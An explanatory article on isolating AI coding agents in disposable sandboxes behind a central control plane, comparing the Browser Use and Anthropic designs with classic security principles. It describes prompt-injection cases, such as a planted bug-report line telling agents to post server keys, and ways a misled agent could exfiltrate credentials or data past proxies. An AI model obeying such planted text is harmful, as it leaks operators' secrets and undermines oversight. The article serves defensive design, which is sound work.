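# Disposable agent sandboxes with a central control plane: isolation, scaling and central permission enforcement

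## What a disposable sandbox and a control plane are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Many agents act by writing and running code. A sandbox is the isolated environment where that code runs, with limited access to files, the network and the host, which is the underlying machine. A sandbox is disposable when its operator can delete it at any time without losing anything important, because it holds no passwords or keys and no record that exists only there. A control plane is a central service that keeps the agent's history and credentials outside the sandbox, carries its requests to the outside world and applies the rules about what it may do.

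Operators separate the two for security, and also for duller reasons: servers crash, and heavy jobs slow down light ones.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer finds that a web shop rejects discount codes typed in lower case. The developer asks an agent to fix this and open a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a shared code repository once others have reviewed it.

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it can do none of this alone. The code around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in the agent except the model. Under the stricter definition in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a harness must have, while the task runs, a loop that alternates between model and action, an interface to tools, a way to manage the text the model receives,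 and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. Those checks are only as trustworthy as the place where the harness runs.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the developer's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command or querying a service. For the discount bug, the model might first request a search of the repository for the word "discount". The harness runs the search, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt to the model. The model might then request to open a file, edit it, run a test, and edit the file again because the test failed. Eventually it requests the command that opens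 the pull request, and then it returns a plain message with no tool call, which ends the loop. One such turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

The model keeps no memory of earlier rounds, so the Codex harness resends the entire conversation each time. The total data sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Bolin explains that OpenAI accepts this mainly so that every request is self-contained and the server doesn't have to store customers' data. As a result, the conversation exists wherever the harness stores it.

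Everything the agent reads goes into the same prompt as the developer's instructions. If a stranger has added a line to the bug report telling AI tools to post the server's keys in a public comment, the model may comply. This is called prompt injection, when text in the data an agent reads steers it as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that nobody has found a cure because a language model just predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whereas a database can keep commands strictly separate from user input. David C thinks the problem may never go away entirely, and advises designers to use ordinary, predictable code to limit what a misled system can do.

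Attackers can reach a coding agent in many ways. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists malicious repositories, pull requests, git histories and the instruction files that coding agents read. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that researchers got three coding agents to reveal secrets by planting text on GitHub.

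### Everything on one machine

The easiest way to build the bug-fixing agent is to put the loop, the repository, the history, the keys and the generated code on one server. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mentions two advantages of this design. File edits are direct calls to the operating system, and nobody has to design interfaces between services.

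To open the pull request, the agent needs an access token for the repository. The harness typically reads it from a file or an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts). The tests that the model writes run on the same machine, often with the same rights, so they can read the token too. An attacker then only has to persuade the model to look for it.

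Checking each tool call before it runs gives limited protection. The harness receives a request to run the test suite, which looks harmless, but the test suite starts another program that reads the token. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, makes the general point that an application can inspect a command before it runs but cannot monitor the processes the command starts.

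If the server crashes, the agent's work is lost. By default, an agent writes its transcript, memory files with standing instructions, and the contents of its working directory to local disk, according to Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, the documentation for a kit that developers use to run Claude agents on their own servers. None of these files survive a restart of the container or a move to another machine. If the server crashes after the model has found the cause of the discount bug but before it has pushed the fix, the next agent starts from the original request. There is also an initial delay because the container has to start before the model can do anything, as Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* points out.

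Agents can also compete with other services for memory and processor time. *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) describes this problem at Browser Use, a company whose agents operate web browsers. The company already ran generated code in a separate sandbox, which dealt with the security problem, but the agent loop still shared a backend with the company's API. An agent that used a lot of memory slowed the API down, and every redeployment of the backend killed all running agents.

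### What containers and microVMs share with the host

How well a sandbox isolates code depends on what it shares with the host. The kernel matters most. It is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. Programs get access to these through system calls to the kernel.

A container is a sandbox that shares the host's kernel. Code inside it has its own view of files, processes and network, but its system calls go to the same kernel that the host and its other containers use, so a flaw in that kernel may let the code out. Operators can block some system calls, but this risks breaking software that needs them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 to run without problems. An agent that installs whatever packages it needs to reproduce a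 bug is close to the worst case, because operators can't easily predict which calls those packages will need.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. Code that takes over this guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine, which shares only the physical hardware and a much narrower layer of software with the host. That layer includes the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines. Agache and colleagues built the Firecracker microVM at Amazon and wrote their portion of the layer in about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a widely used general-purpose equivalent. Their microVMs started in under 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 megabytes of extra memory each, when ordinary virtual machines took seconds to start. That speed makes it practical to discard a virtual machine after one bug fix.

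gVisor, a Google program that intercepts a container's system calls and handles most of them itself, sits between the two. Its overhead depends heavily on the workload. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* puts it at about zero for pure computation, a factor of two for simple system calls, and 10 to 200 times for code that opens and closes many files. Installing a project's dependencies is much like that last case.

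A separate kernel does not protect a key stored inside the sandbox. If the discount agent's microVM holds the repository token and can reach the open internet, an injected instruction can make the agent send the token out without attacking any kernel.

### Where the state goes

Engineers call a program stateless when it keeps nothing that must survive a restart. The state still exists, but it is stored outside the program. The Twelve-Factor App's *VI. Processes*, part of a well-known set of rules for building web services, requires that persistent data go into a separate storage service, typically a database. A process may use its own memory and disk as a brief cache, but its code must never assume that anything stored there will be available later. *IX. Disposability* adds that operators can start or stop such processes at a moment's notice.

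Web servers fit these rules easily, since one request rarely depends on what the last one left on disk. A bug fix does depend on it. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that releases an agent's sandbox between actions and rebuilds it afterwards, and it sets four conditions for doing so safely:

- A controller outside the sandbox holds the conversation and the progress of the task.
- Each action runs as a fresh process and relies on no server, open connection or interactive shell from an earlier action.
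- Files that must last sit in designated directories, and the system can rebuild everything else from a standard image.
- The current action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the outcome.

When the agent breaks one of these, for instance by starting a background server that it needs later, the controller keeps the sandbox. So a sandbox may stop being disposable while the agent is using it.

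An agent's state can be sorted into five kinds, each affected differently when the sandbox is deleted. The conversation is text, so a session log, an append-only record outside the sandbox, can store it cheaply. That outside copy may be incomplete, however. Anthropic's kit writes the transcript to local disk first, then forwards copies to outside storage in batches. If it can't deliver a batch, it drops it, emits an error message and continues.

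Working files are only partly replaceable. The agent can clone the shop's repository again, but its half-finished edit to the discount function exists only in the sandbox until something copies it out or takes a snapshot, a saved copy from which an operator can restore the sandbox. Running processes are harder to restore. If the agent has started the web shop to test it, a snapshot of the files alone restores the shop's code but not the running shop. For the same reason, OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the guide to sandboxes in the company's agent-building kit, distinguishes the harness's record of the run, a live session to which a program can reconnect, and a snapshot of workspace contents that seeds a new sandbox.

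The aim is to keep credentials out of the sandbox. The usual method is a proxy, an intermediary outside the sandbox that adds the key to a request after it leaves.

Effects on outside systems are harder to undo, because deleting or restoring the sandbox doesn't reverse them. Once the agent has opened the pull request, it stays open. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the sandbox to an earlier point removes the report but not the database changes, so the sandbox and the database no longer agree.

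### A control plane on the live path

The term "control plane" comes from network routers. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that a router's data plane moves packets according to rules, while the control plane creates and distributes those rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, applies the same split to its services. The control plane launches a virtual machine through steps such as finding a host with spare capacity, attaching storage and issuing credentials. The running machine belongs to the data plane, which AWS keeps simpler so that it is less likely to fail.

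The benefit is that Amazon's virtual machines keep running even if the service that launches them goes down, as Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* notes. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in US-EAST-1* calls this static stability, meaning that a system keeps working as normal, without having to change anything, while something it depends on is unavailable.

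An agent control plane does similar administrative work, such as creating and deleting sandboxes, but it also carries live requests. In the Browser Use design, the sandbox can reach the model, or anything else outside, only with the control plane's help. AWS would call such a service both a control plane and a data plane. Designers accept this because software can enforce a rule only on the requests that pass through it. Here that software is the gateway, the part of the control plane that tool calls or network requests travel through. (Security engineers call the requirement to check every access, with no way around the check, complete mediation.) As a result, the system loses most of its static stability. If the gateway stops, a test already running in the discount agent's sandbox may finish, but the agent cannot get its next response from the model, so the sandbox sits idle even though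 it is healthy.

### Two layouts

Designers still have to decide where to put the loop. Cundric's names for the two options are "isolate the tool" and "isolate the agent".

When designers isolate the tool, the loop stays on trusted servers outside the sandbox and sends in only the risky operations. Strands Agents' *Sandbox*, the documentation of another kit for building agents, describes a narrow interface through which the loop can run commands or code and read, write, delete or list files. When designers isolate the agent, the loop runs inside the sandbox with the generated code, and the control plane keeps everything of value.

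| | Everything on one machine | Isolate the tool | Isolate the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | On the shared machine | Outside the sandbox, on trusted servers | Inside the sandbox |
| History | Local disk | Outside the sandbox, with the harness or in a session log | Control plane's database |
| Credentials | Files or variables that generated code can read | Outside the sandbox, with the harness or in a separate vault | Control plane; the sandbox gets only a token for its own session |
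| Generated code | On the shared machine | Inside the sandbox | Inside the sandbox, beside the loop |
| Traffic across the boundary | None, as there is no boundary | Commands and file operations go in, output comes back | Model requests and file transfers go out, responses come back |

The meaning of "control plane" depends on the layout. OpenAI uses the term for the harness itself, which makes sense if the agent loop runs outside the sandbox. If the agent runs inside the sandbox, the loop is a client of the control plane.

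When the harness runs inside the sandbox, generated code may be able to tamper with it. A permission check in that harness therefore protects little, and the operator has to put the check in the control plane. OpenAI considers this setup convenient for prototypes but cautions that it puts orchestration and model-directed code inside the same boundary.

Isolating the tool also leaves a gap, because it covers only the tools that someone has moved into the sandbox. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run either way. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that with the shell-only sandbox, the built-in file tools still run directly on the host. So do any servers that supply extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting agents to services. Codex has the same limit. Bolin notes that its sandbox applies to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and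 that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own restrictions.

OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) argues for separating the harness from the sandbox because this keeps credentials away from generated code and a run can survive the loss of its container. These are good reasons to move keys and history out of the sandbox, but they don't determine where the loop should run, since Cundric's design keeps the loop inside the sandbox and stores the keys and history elsewhere. Companies have also moved in opposite directions. Browser Use went from isolating the tool to isolating the agent, while Anthropic moved the loop of its desktop assistant, Cowork, out of the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it did so because any failure while the machine was starting had made the whole product unusable.

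## How two companies built it

Browser Use and Anthropic each published an account of building such a system in early 2026. Browser Use moved the agent loop into the sandbox, while Anthropic moved it out. Both accounts come from people who did the work, so they are good evidence of how the systems operate and what went wrong before. They are weaker evidence that the new design caused the improvements.

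### Browser Use moves the loop in

Browser Use's first agents only operated web browsers. They ran on AWS Lambda, which runs each job in its own isolated environment, and Cundric recalls having no secrets to worry about at that stage. The trouble with the shared backend began when the company let agents write Python, run shell commands and create files. In the system Cundric presented in February 2026, each session has its own microVM, which runs both the agent loop and the code it generates.

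Suppose the developer with the discount-code bug asks a Browser Use agent to try fifty codes on the live shop and save the failures in a spreadsheet. Browser Use requests a microVM from Unikraft, a platform whose virtual machines boot in under a second. The microVM receives three values: the address of the control plane, a session identifier and a session token. It sends the token with every request so that the control plane can match the request to a session. The token does not give access to Amazon, the model provider or the company's database.

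Before the agent begins, a start-up program makes the sandbox harder to inspect. It loads the agent framework from compiled files (the build process has already deleted the readable source), gives up its administrator rights, and removes the three values from the environment variables after copying them into memory. The token has to stay in memory because the framework attaches it to every request, so a determined intruder might still find it. Cundric responds that the token is useless outside the sandbox's private network. Inside the network, it would let the intruder request model calls and reach the session's own files, which the agent could do anyway.

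When the loop needs a decision from the model, it sends its new messages and the token to the control plane. The control plane looks up the session, checks that it is still active, fetches the earlier conversation from the database, adds the new messages and forwards everything to the model provider with the real API key. The control plane therefore resends the whole conversation every round, whereas in Codex the harness does this. If the microVM dies partway through a session, a replacement can continue the conversation. The control plane also handles billing and enforces a spending cap.

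If the model replies with a script that tries the next ten codes, the loop runs it immediately. The control plane could inspect the script first, since every model response passes through it on the way to the sandbox, but the checks Cundric lists cover only whether the session is valid, how much it has spent and which files it may reach. Central enforcement here therefore covers the company's credentials and budget, while the microVM has to contain whatever the agent does locally.

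The spreadsheet takes a different route. A program in the sandbox watches the working directory and periodically copies changed files to S3, Amazon's file storage. The program has no S3 credentials, so it sends the paths of the changed files to the control plane, which uses its own credentials to produce a presigned URL for each file. A presigned URL is a web address containing a cryptographic signature, and for a limited time S3 will accept an upload from anyone who has it. The sandbox then uploads the spreadsheet directly to S3. Downloads work the same way.

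Signed addresses keep large files from passing through the control plane, which is presumably their purpose. But the control plane receives only each file's path, so it can't check what the agent is uploading. The uploads are also an exception to Cundric's statement that the control plane is the agent's only way to reach anything outside its machine. Any changes made since the last periodic copy are lost if the microVM disappears.

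The control plane keeps nothing between requests because the history is in the database. Browser Use can therefore run many identical copies of it behind a load balancer and add more automatically when their processors get busy. Each session has its own microVM, which suspends when idle until the next request. A hundred agents running heavy scripts need a hundred microVMs but hardly any extra control-plane capacity, since scripts make no model calls while they run.

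Developers can run the same sandbox image as an ordinary container on a laptop, or start hundreds of copies for evaluations. For these runs, the company can swap in a component that calls the model directly and keeps the history in memory, but tests run this way don't exercise the token check or the proxy.

Cundric acknowledges that the design adds a network hop to every operation and requires deploying three services instead of one. Cundric calls the extra hop "noise" compared with the time a model takes to respond. That is plausible, since models often take seconds, but the account includes no measurements.

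### What Browser Use changed afterwards

Browser Use has since replaced much of the underlying infrastructure. This includes the infrastructure for the remote browsers it rents out, which are separate from the agent sandboxes but also ran on Unikraft. Browser Use's *How We Made Cloud Browsers Faster* explains that engineers had to add host machines by hand, and that a surge in demand beyond the machines' capacity could cause downtime. The company rebuilt this service on Firecracker and wrote a control plane that adds hosts automatically. In a stress test with 10,000 sessions, every browser started, with a median creation time of 825 milliseconds. The layers in the February diagram could each scale on their own only if hardware kept being added beneath them.

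The agent sandboxes also moved, to a managed Amazon service that still gives each session its own microVM. Cundric described the new setup in *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, about half a year after the February account. The session token now arrives with each task, so it isn't stored in the machine's settings between runs. Amazon stops a machine after 15 idle minutes and replaces it after eight hours at most.

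Cundric repeats the motto of the February account, that an agent should have "nothing worth stealing and nothing worth preserving". The second half now fits a little less well, because each session has a one-gigabyte workspace that survives stops and restarts. The agent keeps a small database there because some of its state takes a lot of work to rebuild. Amazon wipes the workspace after 14 idle days or when Browser Use updates the runtime version, so Cundric treats it as a cache and relies on the control plane to recover after a wipe. The agent's software also now sends requests in the model provider's usual format, and the control plane swaps the session token for the real key. Requests in that format normally include the conversation so far, so the sandbox probably assembles its own history again.

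The network rules matter more, because they let the new sandbox connect to any public HTTPS address as well as the control plane. The agent needs this access to reach remote browsers and signed file addresses. In the same text, Cundric writes that the sandbox has no direct access to the outside world, which contradicts these rules if taken literally. If a malicious web page misleads the discount-code agent, the agent has no API key to give away, but it could send the shop's data to a stranger's server without going through the control plane. It has to use the control plane only for actions that need the company's credentials.

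### Anthropic takes the loop out

Managed Agents is a hosted service on which Anthropic's customers run their own agents. The first version kept everything in one container, so a crash lost the session. Containers that hung were harder to deal with, because Anthropic's engineers could see only a stream of events from outside. A bug in the harness, a dropped network packet and an offline container all looked the same in that stream. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container. But the containers often held customers' data, and Anthropic writes that this essentially left it unable to debug.

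Customers also complained about using the agent with code in a private network. The harness was designed for everything the agent worked on to be in the same container, so these customers had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness in their own.

In the redesign that Anthropic published on 8 April 2026, the service has three parts: the session log, a harness and a sandbox. A small set of calls connects them.

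| Call | What happens |
|---|---|
| `provision({resources})` | The service creates a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `execute(name, input)` | The harness sends a tool's name and input, and gets text back |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | The harness adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | The service starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | The new harness fetches the session's log |

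In the bug fix example, the developer's request arrives as an event in the log. A harness picks it up and calls Claude before any sandbox exists. Claude returns a request to search the shop's repository for the word "discount". The search has to run in a sandbox, so the harness has one created with a copy of the repository inside, then sends the search through `execute`. The result comes back as text, and the harness calls Claude again with it. The harness writes events to the log throughout.

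The harness has no information about what is at the other end of `execute`, which might be a container, a customer's MCP server or a phone. One agent can therefore use several sandboxes at once, and agents can hand sandboxes to one another. Anthropic says earlier models weren't capable of deciding which of several environments to send work to.

If the sandbox crashes, the harness treats the failure like any other tool error and passes it to Claude, which can retry in a new sandbox. Claude would then have to redo any half-finished edit, using the log as a guide. In a June account, Anthropic added that the service saves a checkpoint of the container when a session goes idle. The checkpoint helps with pauses, but not with a crash in the middle of an edit.

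If the harness crashes, the service calls `wake`, and the new harness reads the log with `getSession` and continues from the last event. Anthropic doesn't discuss what happens if the harness crashes after the sandbox has pushed the fix but before the result reaches the log. The log would then contain a request with no outcome, and the new harness couldn't determine from the log alone whether the push happened. TenonAgent guards against a similar loss by requiring the controller to record an action's outcome before releasing the sandbox.

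The log also helps with long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses summarise or drop older material, and they may drop something the agent needs later. In Managed Agents, the harness can shorten what the model sees without changing the log. Another call, `getEvents`, retrieves any part of the log, such as the events just before a test began to fail.

Anthropic also wants the harness to be replaceable because a newer model can make parts of it unnecessary. Its engineers had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared its context limit, so they made the harness clear the context at intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so the workaround was no longer needed.

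### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

An attacker who stole tokens from the single container could start new sessions without the original restrictions and delegate work to them. Anthropic considered giving agents tokens with narrower rights, but this relied on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with limited access, which Anthropic thought unreliable as models improve. It instead put the tokens where generated code can't reach them, using a method that depends on the kind of tool.

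For Git, the service uses the repository's access token to clone the repository while setting up the sandbox. It also configures the "remote", the setting that determines where Git pushes changes, to use the token, so the agent can push the discount fix without handling the token itself. The April account doesn't make clear where the token is stored. If it were part of the remote's address, Git would normally save it in a plain text file that any program in the sandbox could read. By June, Anthropic listed GitHub tokens among the secrets kept in a vault outside the sandbox, which a proxy decrypts when needed. That would avoid the problem.

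The vault is an encrypted store for credentials. When Claude calls an MCP tool, say to update the bug report in a ticketing system, the call goes to a proxy along with a session token. The proxy uses the token to find the right credentials in the vault and makes the request itself. The harness never receives the credentials either.

Command-line programs posed a harder problem because they expect to find a key in an environment variable. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, describes a workaround in which the sandbox holds a placeholder. When a request leaves for an approved domain, the service replaces the placeholder with the real key at the network boundary. If a customer changes a key in the vault, running sessions use the new one on their next call.

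This protection depends on the list of approved domains. Anthropic's technical reference for the service describes an "unrestricted" option, which substitutes the key in requests to any host that the sandbox's network policy allows. If the network policy is also unrestricted, an injected instruction could presumably make the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server, with the real key filled in by the service.

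Even a perfect vault only prevents credentials from being stolen. The proxy attaches them to any valid request the session makes, so a misled agent can still push harmful code or close the wrong ticket.

### Why the first response arrives sooner

Anthropic measured time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and the first piece of the model's response. After the split, the median wait fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, the wait exceeded by only the slowest 5% of sessions, fell by more than 90%.

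In the old design, every session had to wait for a container to start, clone the repository, boot a process and fetch pending events, even if the user only had a question that needed no tools. In the new design, the harness can call Claude as soon as it has the pending events, so responses start sooner even though the model is no faster.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the slow cases improved more, but it may be because container set-up made up a larger share of their wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model always needs two seconds to start responding. If the container takes three seconds to set up, removing that step cuts the wait from five seconds to two, or by 60%. If a large repository stretches the set-up to 20 seconds, removing it cuts the wait from 22 seconds to two, or by 91%.

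A session that needs a sandbox still has to wait for one, and time to first token doesn't include that wait. In the April account, the sandbox starts at the first tool call that needs it, so some of the delay moves to that point. In the June account, the environment starts while Claude reasons, which should hide most of the delay.

Browser Use can't do this because its agent loop runs inside the microVM and can't start until the machine has booted. It relies instead on microVMs that boot in under a second. Moving the loop out of the sandbox saves more time when sandboxes are slow to start. Anthropic reports the gain only in percentages, so readers can't tell how many seconds it saved.

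### What each placement protects

Both companies keep their real keys away from generated code. They differ in what else they trust.

At Browser Use, the loop and the generated code run in the same machine without administrator rights. The control plane stores the history safely, but the history comes from the loop, so malicious code that took over the loop could send false entries, such as a passing result for a test that never ran. Anthropic's harness writes the log from outside the sandbox. Generated code can still return false output, but it can't erase the record of the command that the harness sent.

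The outside harness can also stop a tool call before it reaches the sandbox. Managed Agents lets customers require human approval for particular tools, and code in the sandbox can't turn off that requirement. But NVIDIA's warning still applies to both companies, because neither can see everything that a permitted command then does.

An advantage of Browser Use's design is that a loop that leaks memory or crashes on strange input harms only one session in one microVM. Anthropic's harness runs on trusted servers but reads text from untrusted sandboxes, so a flaw in how it handles that text would be more serious. Keeping credentials away from the harness limits the damage, but an attacker who controlled the harness could still make calls through the proxy for that session.

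Anthropic's harness sends every command and file edit over the network, whereas the Browser Use loop runs them locally and contacts the control plane mainly for model calls. The network trips would add a noticeable delay for an agent that makes hundreds of small edits, although neither company has published a figure for it.

### Moving Managed Agents to the customer

Anthropic argued that the interfaces between its components made few assumptions about where each one runs, and its later releases made some use of this. In May 2026, it let customers run the sandboxes on their own infrastructure or with providers such as Cloudflare and Modal (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The Decoder pointed out that the loop stayed on Anthropic's servers. In November, Anthropic opened a private beta in which customers also run the harness, the credential store and the session log, while developers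 keep the same core programming interface (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). This supports the argument about replaceable parts better than the April account could, because these components now run outside Anthropic's infrastructure.

The model still runs outside the customer's network. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) describes what data still leaves that network, based on the documentation and not on running the beta. Every tool result goes to the model provider, including the contents of files the agent reads. An allowlist limits where the agent can connect, but not what reaches the model. Customers who use Anthropic's own API also send session, agent and environment identifiers with each model call, and they have no setting to turn this off.

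Self-hosting customers maintain the server, the database and the workers. They also have to decide how long to keep session logs, because the server never deletes sessions based on age. These logs make it possible to replace a crashed harness, but they also accumulate everything the agent has read. According to Vonk, Anthropic keeps transcripts in the hosted version until the customer deletes them, so its zero-data-retention agreements don't cover the service.

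Customers who host the sandbox also become responsible for the security settings. They enforce the allowlist in their own firewall, Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*. The credential proxy covers MCP tools and what Anthropic calls "supported API calls", and Pogorelec advises checking any other service before an agent goes live.

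### What the builders' accounts leave open

Anthropic's latency figures compare a new system with an old one, without a control group of similar sessions that kept running on the old design over the same period. Other improvements could therefore account for part of the drop. The explanation about container start-up is convincing enough that the split probably caused most of it. But the size of the gain depends on how many sessions never needed a sandbox, which Anthropic doesn't report. Neither company reports how often sandboxes crashed or how many sessions recovered without losing work.

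Browser Use's account has a different weakness. Cundric gives good reasons for moving the agent loop out of the shared backend, but they don't show that the loop had to go into the sandbox. The problems came from running the loop and the API in one process. Moving the loop to a separate group of trusted servers, which is roughly what Anthropic built, would also have fixed them.

Both companies also sell the systems they describe, and companies whose rebuilds went badly have less reason to write about them. At launch, Managed Agents cost $0.08 per session-hour plus the usual model charges, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* (2026). Cundric's second account ends with an invitation to use Browser Use's paid cloud service. In Anthropic's internal tests, according to the same Help Net Security article, Managed Agents raised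 success rates on file-generation tasks by up to 10 percentage points over standard prompting loops. That comparison covers the whole product, including a harness that Anthropic had tuned, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the parts.

Neither account includes an attack test. In April 2026 the security firm Pluto Security tested Managed Agents by running its own agents on the service and probing the sandbox from inside. The researchers could not get around the outbound proxy, and they considered the vault the platform's strongest protection because its secrets never enter the sandbox. But code in the sandbox could read any secret a customer had put in a prompt, a mounted file or an ordinary environment variable. The test came before June's placeholder scheme, so it doesn't cover it.

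The researchers were more critical of the default settings. A developer who followed the quickstart guide got an agent with all eight built-in tools enabled, no human approval for any of them and unrestricted internet access. MCP tools did require approval by default. When the researchers restricted the network to a single host, the service still allowed connections to several of its own hosts. They also found that a customer can delete a session along with its entire append-only log.

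Pluto Security noted in a companion guide that, at the time, one API key gave access to every agent, session and event log in a customer's workspace, and the service could not give different developers different rights. An attacker who stole that key from a developer's laptop could have reached all of it without breaking into a sandbox.

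## What security theory promises

Computer scientists worked out the case for a central checkpoint in the 1970s, when many people began to share one computer and some of them could write their own programs. An agent in a sandbox resembles such a user because it has good reasons to run code, but its operator can't assume that the code is harmless.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine at the same time. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a panel's plan for making this safe. The plan centres on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It must meet three requirements:

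- Every access goes through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson shows how an ordinary system of the time failed all three. The Honeywell 635 computer's hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran without that check. GCOS III could not serve as the monitor itself, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

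In an agent system, the gateway would be the monitor. Meeting the first requirement then depends on the network around the sandbox, and the second requirement is the reason to keep permission checks outside the sandbox.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet. The part of the gateway that applies the rules may be small, but the security claim also depends on the code that reads incoming requests, the session-token check, the network rules and the virtual machine. The trusted computing base is all the code that must work correctly for such a claim to hold. Amazon's portion of the Firecracker microVM alone is about 50,000 lines, which is more than anyone is likely to test completely.

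Anderson also warned that when testers fail to break into a system, its security is still unknown, because the result depends on how good the testers were. By that standard, Pluto Security's failure to get around Anthropic's outbound proxy is encouraging but proves little about the proxy's security.

The reference monitor also depends on the system correctly identifying every user. A session token identifies only the session, so it doesn't show whether a request originated with the developer or in a stranger's text.

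### Complete mediation and least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for secure systems. One is complete mediation, which matches Anderson's first requirement and also covers start-up, recovery and maintenance. A single check at the start of a session isn't enough, because someone may withdraw a right during the session.

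Another is least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the rights the job needs. The agent that fixes the discount bug needs to read one repository, push to one new branch and open one pull request. Even if it follows a planted instruction, it can't delete the main branch or read the payroll code. But the operator has to list these rights before knowing how the agent will solve the problem. The tests may need a payment provider's test account, for example. Rights that are too narrow make the agent fail, so operators are tempted to grant extra ones.

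*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) extends least privilege from an agent's rights to the information it receives. In the proposed framework, a persistent agent keeps the user's profile and starts a disposable agent for each task. A filter gives the disposable agent only the data that the task requires, and a firewall with fixed rules checks every message to or from the outside. In the paper's example, a travel agent searches for flights and receives a planted instruction to pay a fraudulent $500 charge. A flight search needs dates but no card number, so an agent given only the dates could not pay the charge.

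The filter in this framework adjusts its policy by learning from earlier tasks, which makes it harder to verify than the firewall. Zhang and colleagues keep the firewall separate so that a mistake in the filter's learned policy can't override the firewall's fixed rules.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counts least privilege among the staples of information security but finds that simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". This is a bad sign for disposable sandboxes with a central control plane, which rely on both of the latter principles.

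### The confused deputy

Checking every request doesn't stop a harmful one that looks legitimate. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. It also wrote debugging output to whatever file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

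Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify an object and give the holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different.

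A gateway that holds credentials can also become a confused deputy, because it adds them to any permitted request, regardless of whose words prompted it. The operator could follow Hardy and give the session a reference to one branch of one repository, with no general right to push. That limits what a stranger can reach but doesn't remove the confusion. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code that could reliably use the right capability for each file, whereas a language model reads the developer's words and the stranger's in the same prompt before choosing, so it may follow the stranger's.

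Lists of approved websites have a similar weakness. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting every function the agent can reach through it. If the discount agent is allowed to contact a code-hosting site to push its fix, it may also be able to upload the shop's code to a stranger's account on that site.

### Brooker's box

In *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026), Marc Brooker argued that the right way to control an agent is to put it in a box. Brooker is an AWS engineer working on agent safety and policy, so the products in question are partly Brooker's own.

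Brooker starts from the fact that a model's output does nothing until a tool carries it out. People use agents because they can deal with situations that nobody planned for. Training and careful prompts have to restrict that flexibility, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about the result. Brooker accepts that these methods make agents more successful and cheaper to run, but for safety wants a deterministic layer outside the agent, ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same request.

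AWS sells the parts of such a box as AgentCore. AgentCore Runtime gives each session an isolated environment for its agent loop and generated code. AgentCore Gateway carries the session's tool calls. The Runtime blocks network packets to any other destination, which makes the gateway "the singular hole in the box".

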